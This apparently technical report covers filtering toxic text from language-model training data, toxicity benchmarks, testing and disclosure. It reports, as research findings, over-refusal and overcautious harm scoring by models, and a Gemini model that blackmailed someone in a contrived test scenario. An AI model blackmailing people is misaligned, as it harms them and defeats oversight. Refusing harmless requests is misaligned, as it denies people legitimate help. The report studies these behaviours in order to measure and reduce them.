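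Changing the kind of explanation is a better remedy than removing all of it, because reasons worked much better than bare examples in *Teaching Claude Why*. For example, a reply that traces a conspiracy theory to a forged document gives the model a reason to reject the theory without lecturing anyone. Developers can also write for adults and limit the share of text in any one format.

### The slant of the model that writes the text

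Synthetic text passes on the judgement of the model that wrote it. *Safety Pretraining* found that Llama models were poor judges of harm. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harm score of 4 to a student's project for motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure, and a smaller Llama gave a 3 to an article about rainfall and climate change. The researchers therefore used other models for scoring, but they still used Llama 3.1 8B for rewriting, and it may have been similarly overcautious across 100 billion tokens of text.

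The scoring rules are also biased. A page can score 2 for briefly mentioning political or religious beliefs, and the researchers rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, so a harmless page about Ramadan could be rewritten as a lesson on a sensitive topic. That would be a milder form of the mistake made by detectors that treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity.

Such details can survive into the finished assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* removed every example that cited certain articles of the constitution from post-training. The model trained with comments from the start still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. This persistence is welcome only if the added text is right.

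Using several models to write the text, as Tice and colleagues did, should reduce the influence of any one model's tendencies, but it won't remove a bias that the models share. People from the groups concerned need to read a sample, and developers should keep the original page next to the altered version so that reviewers can see what changed.

### A plan for mixing and comparison runs

A developer could run the missing experiment at modest cost. The plan below uses a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of web text, the same sizes as in the small trials in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

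Suppose the pages average 500 tokens and 0.3% of them are hateful, the share that Mendu and colleagues found in C4 for hate and violence. The corpus then has 600,000 hateful pages. The developer selects an equal number of harmless pages and has language models write four replies of 100 tokens for every page:

1.2 million pages × 4 replies × 100 tokens = 480 million tokens

This is 0.48% of the corpus, close to the share that worked for the inserted comments. The replies to hateful pages dispute the claims, and the replies to harmless pages are ordinary conversation. The harmless set should include many pages in African American English and many that mention minority groups, so that the model does not learn to dispute text because of its dialect or the group it mentions. At the prices used earlier, writing the replies would cost about $600, and reading the pages and instructions would cost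 about $200.

The developer then trains seven versions, each on the same total number of tokens.

| Version | Hateful pages | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kept | More web pages |
| Filtered | Replaced with other web pages | More web pages |
| Counter-speech | Kept | Replies directly after the pages they answer |
| Separate replies | Kept | The same replies as separate documents |
| Masked | Kept, but the model does not learn to predict them | Replies directly after the pages they answer |
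| Labelled | Kept, with a label on every sentence | More web pages |
| Rewritten | Replaced with rewritten versions | More web pages |

The comparison between counter-speech and separate replies is the most important one. If the two models behave alike, a reply does not need to follow the claim, and the developer could add well-written articles instead. If the model trained on counter-speech behaves better, part of the improvement comes from pairing the reply with the claim. The masked version shows whether learning to predict the hateful pages does harm or helps the model understand the replies.

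At six operations per parameter per token, each run needs about 10²¹ operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $4 an hour, a run takes about 710 chip-hours and costs $2,800. Training each version three times, to see how much results vary by chance, would cost about $60,000.

All the models should receive the same post-training. This stage is worth repeating with dialogues in the style of the replies, because the inserted comments had their full effect only with matching post-training. The developer should test every model before post-training, after it, and again after a round of training on harmless mathematics. Before the first run, the developer should write down what would count as success. For example, the model with counter-speech might have to dispute more hateful claims than the ordinary and separate-reply models, without writing more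 unprompted abuse or refusing more harmless questions about minorities.

A disappointing result at this size would not rule out a benefit in a larger model. On the dilemmas about risky actions, inserted comments improved the small model by about 2 percentage points and the larger one by 18. The developer could therefore repeat the ordinary version and the most promising alternative with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, at about $25,000 per run.

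The developer can start from a saved copy of the ordinary model and add all the replies in the last tenth of training, which costs less than $300. The experimental results conflict on whether starting this late is enough. If it is, the developer can correct a bad batch of replies and try again without repeating the first nine-tenths of the run.

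## Testing the trained model and disclosing what was filtered

A filter's statistics describe the corpus, so the developer has to test the model separately. A model trained on filtered text may still write abuse in response to provocative prompts, and it may be worse at tasks unrelated to abuse. To judge the result, outsiders also need to know what the filter removed, but few developers publish this information.

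### A test plan

| Subject | Test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Sample many texts with no prompt, with harmless prompts and with toxic prompts | Grading with the detector that filtered the corpus |
| Recognising toxicity | Train a small classifier on the model's internal representations, or train the model itself on labelled examples | Using only easy examples |
| General ability | Measure loss on ordinary text, and test question answering | Judging by fluency, which can survive a large loss of ability |
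| Dialect and identity | Measure loss for each group, and have people rate answers to the same request in two dialects | Treating a small difference in loss as proof of fairness |
| Over-refusal | Ask harmless questions that sound harmful, including many that mention minorities | Reporting one average for all groups |

Every result needs a comparison model of the same size with the same post-training. As in the threshold experiments, the best comparison is a model trained on a random sample of the unfiltered corpus, equal in size to the filtered corpus.

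The developer should test both models before and after post-training, with any guardrail model switched off. Otherwise, a guardrail can hide a fault that reappears when someone removes the guardrail. For this reason, OpenAI tested its model without outer safeguards for the benchmarks in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Most of the toxicity figures for filtered models come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of 100,000 openings of English web texts, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The model continues each opening 25 times, for 20 tokens at a time, and a detector scores every continuation from 0 to 1. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*, and there are *m* prompts, the two standard measures are:

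expected maximum toxicity = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

probability of toxicity = share of prompts for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ > 0.5

Expected maximum toxicity and the probability of toxicity both use only the worst of the 25 continuations for each prompt. If the worst score is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.45 for another, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.675 and the probability of toxicity is 50%.

A developer should publish both measures. The probability of toxicity, which the earlier tables use, has a sharp cut-off, so a fall in the worst score from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a complete success even though the expected maximum hardly changes. In experiments by Welbl and colleagues, the strictest training-data filter lowered the probability of toxicity after toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.41, while the expected maximum fell from 0.72 to 0.47.

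Neither measure gives the share of all outputs that are toxic. If each continuation has the same chance *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵:

| Toxic share of single outputs | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

A filter that cut toxic output from 20% to 10% would therefore look almost useless by this measure. The share of individual outputs that are toxic is easy to calculate from the same data and easier to understand.

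The short continuations also cause errors. Twenty tokens often give too little context to judge, and the last word can be cut off partway, so that "assistant" becomes "ass" and the detector flags it. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with longer samples and removed the unfinished sentence at the end. The overall results were similar, but the detector agreed with human raters more often on longer texts.

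### Filtering and grading with the same detector

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter C4 and to evaluate the models trained on it. They chose it for filtering because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". Using the same classifier for both makes the filter look better than it is, since the model has learned to avoid the text that the classifier flags. Toxic text that Perspective misses stays in the corpus, and the evaluation then misses the same kind of text in the model's output.

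Suppose an unfiltered model writes 100 abusive texts during a test. The detector recognises 60 that contain slurs and misses 40 that are politely worded. If developers use the same detector to filter the training data, the new model might write only 10 texts with slurs but still write 40 politely worded ones. Abuse would appear to fall by 83% when measured with the detector, but it would actually fall by 50%.

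Welbl and colleagues avoided this by using a separate classifier when they filtered the models' output instead of the training data. A separate classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Detoxify is likely to miss some of the same things as Perspective, because both learned from Jigsaw's comments. Perspective's shutdown forces most developers to switch to a new grader anyway. They should also use it to rescore the comparison model's outputs, because earlier published scores will no longer be comparable.

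### What human raters found

In the same study, people rated 300 samples from each model or combination of methods. They read each prompt with its continuation and judged whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. The wording matters for toxic prompts because a model can continue an ugly story without making it worse.

The average human toxicity rating fell with every method, roughly in line with Perspective's average score, so filtering did reduce toxicity. But among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the filtering became stricter or the researchers combined methods. After the strongest measures, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be non-toxic.

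As toxic outputs become rarer, a larger share of the outputs a detector marks as toxic are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless ones. If 400 of a model's 10,000 outputs are toxic, the detector marks 320 of them and 48 harmless ones, so 87% of its marks are correct. If filtering the training data cuts the toxic outputs to 20, the detector marks 16 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so only 24% of its marks are correct.

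Mentions of identity caused a disproportionate share of the false alarms, so the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's flagged outputs. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering toxicity scores further would make the output less toxic to a human reader.

Human ratings are expensive, and a random sample from a filtered model contains very little that is toxic. The researchers therefore picked a larger share of high-scoring texts and corrected for this with weights. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs score above 0.5. People read all 100, along with 200 of the other 9,900, and find 30 toxic texts in the first group and 2 in the second. Each text in the second group stands for 49.5 outputs, so the estimate is:

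30 + 2 × 49.5 = 129 toxic outputs, or 1.3%

The detector missed most of these texts, and someone reading only the flagged outputs would never have found the missed ones. The estimate is uncertain because so much of it depends on two texts, so a larger sample of the low-scoring group would be worth reading.

Raters also need a rule for reclaimed slurs. Welbl and colleagues thought it unsafe for a model to use them, because a model doesn't belong to any group, but accepted that this would be the wrong rule for some applications.

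### Loss and output by dialect

The loss comparisons described earlier can reveal a bias but cannot rule one out, because a model can predict a group's writing fairly well while almost never producing anything like it.

Welbl and colleagues tested an output filter that picked the best of several samples. It raised the loss on Wikipedia sentences by 0.09 to 0.13 per token for every group they checked. Such small, similar increases don't rule out severe bias against one group. By the bound described earlier, even a filter that rejected 999 in every 1,000 texts about female actors would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.07 per token.

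The developer therefore needs to look at what the model writes. One simple test is to give the filtered and unfiltered models neutral prompts, such as the first half of a sentence about an actor, and compare how often they mention each group. Another test uses the matched texts from the dialect audit. Both models answer the same questions written in African American English and in White-aligned English, and people who know both dialects rate the answers for accuracy, relevance and tone without being told which model wrote them.

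### Refusing too much

Developers now often report over-refusal alongside safety, which makes sense because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's open-weight model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

These rates depend heavily on post-training. During reinforcement learning, Beam's safety model became better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, and a later stage partly reversed both changes. The rates also depend on model size. In an early trial with the same data and method, enlarging the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% but lowered its score on harmful requests by 3.1%. A developer who compares a filtered model with a smaller predecessor could easily attribute an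 improvement to the filter when it came from the larger size.

A refusal rate also does not count answers that help but lecture the user first. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted excessive or judgmental caveats as well as refusals. Developers who add counter-speech or moral lessons to a corpus have particular reason to count both.

### Why a behaviour can survive the removal of its examples

Testing matters most when a developer assumes that the filter worked because the examples are gone. This assumption can be wrong for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the post-training stage in which a pretrained model learns from example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, traced most safety-related traits of Gemini models to pretraining combined with SFT, rather than to later reinforcement learning.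 Removing the bad answers from the SFT examples often worked poorly.

In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, from June 2026, the team set out seven possible reasons, which fall into five groups:

- The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the model generalises from these to stronger ones.
- The model picks up the teacher's traits from answers that have nothing to do with them. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it happens when both models started from the same initial parameters.
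- The model infers what sort of assistant would write the remaining answers, and adopts that assistant's other traits too. It may have met this character in pretraining or pieced it together from the examples.
- The prompts are to blame. They may leave open how to behave in the test situation, so that the model falls back on pretraining, or they may themselves push it towards the trait.
- Pretraining has already fixed the trait, and no set of examples would remove it.

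The team studied three traits of Gemini: expressing distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, refusing to believe that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a highly contrived scenario. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these traits. They used the same prompts each time and changed only the teacher that wrote the answers.

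The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when a larger Gemini model wrote the answers, but largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers or answers from two other companies' models. These two traits therefore came mostly from the answers. Distress fell when the team switched to the Olmo prompts, and changing which model wrote the answers made little difference to it.

The team then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two competing answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for all the others removed the date confusion, but dropping the same prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

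A plausible explanation is that deleting answers leaves a gap, which the model fills by generalising from the remaining ones, whereas replacing them gives it something else to learn. Very little leftover data may be enough to affect the model. Blackmail rose when Gemini had written the answers to just 89 prompts, under 1% of the total. These prompts came from a safety dataset, and one of the models had refused to answer them.

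Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because the teacher and the student had different initial parameters. Pretraining alone can't explain the date confusion and blackmail, because changing the teacher removed them. The team could not tell whether the model was generalising from faint examples or adopting a whole character.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, ran a similar test on Olmo 3 itself, with about 25,000 fine-tuning examples. They ranked the examples by how much each one probably contributed to a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The phrase "your feelings are valid" appeared in some form in only about 0.2% of the examples, yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did not make the model use it less. Training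 only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours, which suggests that the model had already learned them as part of acting like an assistant.

The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce. Filtering also worked when the bad behaviour came from one known source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. The rate was zero when a language model chose the worst half of the data for removal, compared with 13.9% when data was removed at random.

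The results of the two studies seem to conflict on changing the answers, but this may be because their methods differed. Rosser and Lee removed only the markers for bold type from every example, and the model used bold as often as before. Google DeepMind replaced each answer entirely with one from another model.

These findings all concern post-training, where thousands of examples adjust a model that already knows how to behave in many ways. A pretraining filter acts before the model has learned anything, and the experiments on toxicity and biology show that it can change the resulting model. Still, replacing examples worked when deleting them did not, which is modest evidence for counter-speech and fits the pretraining experiments in which added text did more than filtering.

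### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests, because developers publish so little about their filters. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the filtering methods into eight kinds, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and unspecified "safety policies". They found that the descriptions had become vaguer over time.

The earliest models covered, such as BERT, had no harmful-text filter to disclose. Their developers relied on sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and books. A second group was fairly open about filtering. The C4 corpus, for example, is available with and without its word-list filter. Most developers of recent models publish neither their filtering code nor its results. Many still fill in standard documentation forms, but with very general statements. The ten models without any account of harm filtering include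 GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes Reflection's quality filters in detail but gives its filter for harmful content only one paragraph. Simple rules cut the English web text from 47.0 trillion tokens to 14.9 trillion, and a classifier cut that to 6.7 trillion. For a detector that finds garbled pages in scanned documents, Reflection reports a precision of 89.5%, a recall of 92.0% and a false-alarm rate of 0.06% on clean pages. The paragraph on harmful content gives no threshold, error rate or share of text removed, so readers cannot tell how often that filter discarded pages of sex education.

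The developers of the leading closed models disclose even less about filtering. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has one sentence on data filtering, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. OpenAI also attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in the pretraining data, but doesn't describe those changes. In the June 2026 system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the summary of training mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". This confirms that Anthropic used a classifier, but the summary doesn't specify what the classifier was meant to detect. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the equivalent section for the company's November models.

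Some secrecy about filtering is reasonable. A full list of the papers removed by a biological weapons filter would show attackers what to read, and a published word list helps people write text that evades the filter. Publishing the share of text removed or the false-positive rate on African American English carries neither risk.

### The European Union's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a recent example. The form covers data sources in some detail, with separate sections for public datasets, licensed material, web crawling, user data and synthetic text, but it gives much less space to what happened to the data afterwards.

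The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the last one. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, so a reader could not tell from the form that a filter had removed half of a corpus.

The form's section on filtering, "Removal of illegal content", is for a general description of the measures taken. OpenAI wrote that these "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. It gave no figures, and the form has no field for them.

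The heading also leaves out most of the filtering this report covers, because much toxic text is legal, as are pornography for adults and most of the biology that a weapons filter removes. A developer can therefore complete this section without mentioning its toxicity filter or any harmless text that a filter removed by mistake. The form includes a question about whether the developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but that question concerns copyright holders' right to opt out of data mining.

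### A disclosure checklist

A developer could answer most of the following in a page or two, using figures that a careful team will already have.

1. The written definition of each kind of harm, with examples of borderline texts that the filter should keep and remove.
2. Every detector used, with its exact version, the source of its training labels and any prompt. Include word lists and site lists in full where this is safe.
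3. The order of the filters, the threshold for each, and whether they act on pages, sentences or tokens.
4. What happened to marked text: deletion, masking, labelling or rewriting.
5. The number of documents and tokens removed at each stage, broken down by language and source.
6. Precision and recall on pages from the actual corpus, with the number of pages that people read and who labelled them.
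7. False-positive and false-negative rates for each dialect and identity group tested, including the effects of the language and quality filters.
8. Any text added to the corpus: the amount, the model that wrote it, its instructions, the stage of training, and the error rate in a human-checked sample.
9. Results for the filtered model and a comparison model, before and after post-training, for every row of the test plan.
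10. The detector that graded the output, and whether it or its training data played any part in the filtering.
11. The number of human raters and samples, and how far the raters agreed.
12. For dangerous knowledge, the computation and data needed to restore the ability by further training.
13. A random sample of the removed text, or a way for outside researchers to examine one.
14. Anything withheld, the reason, and the name of any outside body that has seen it.
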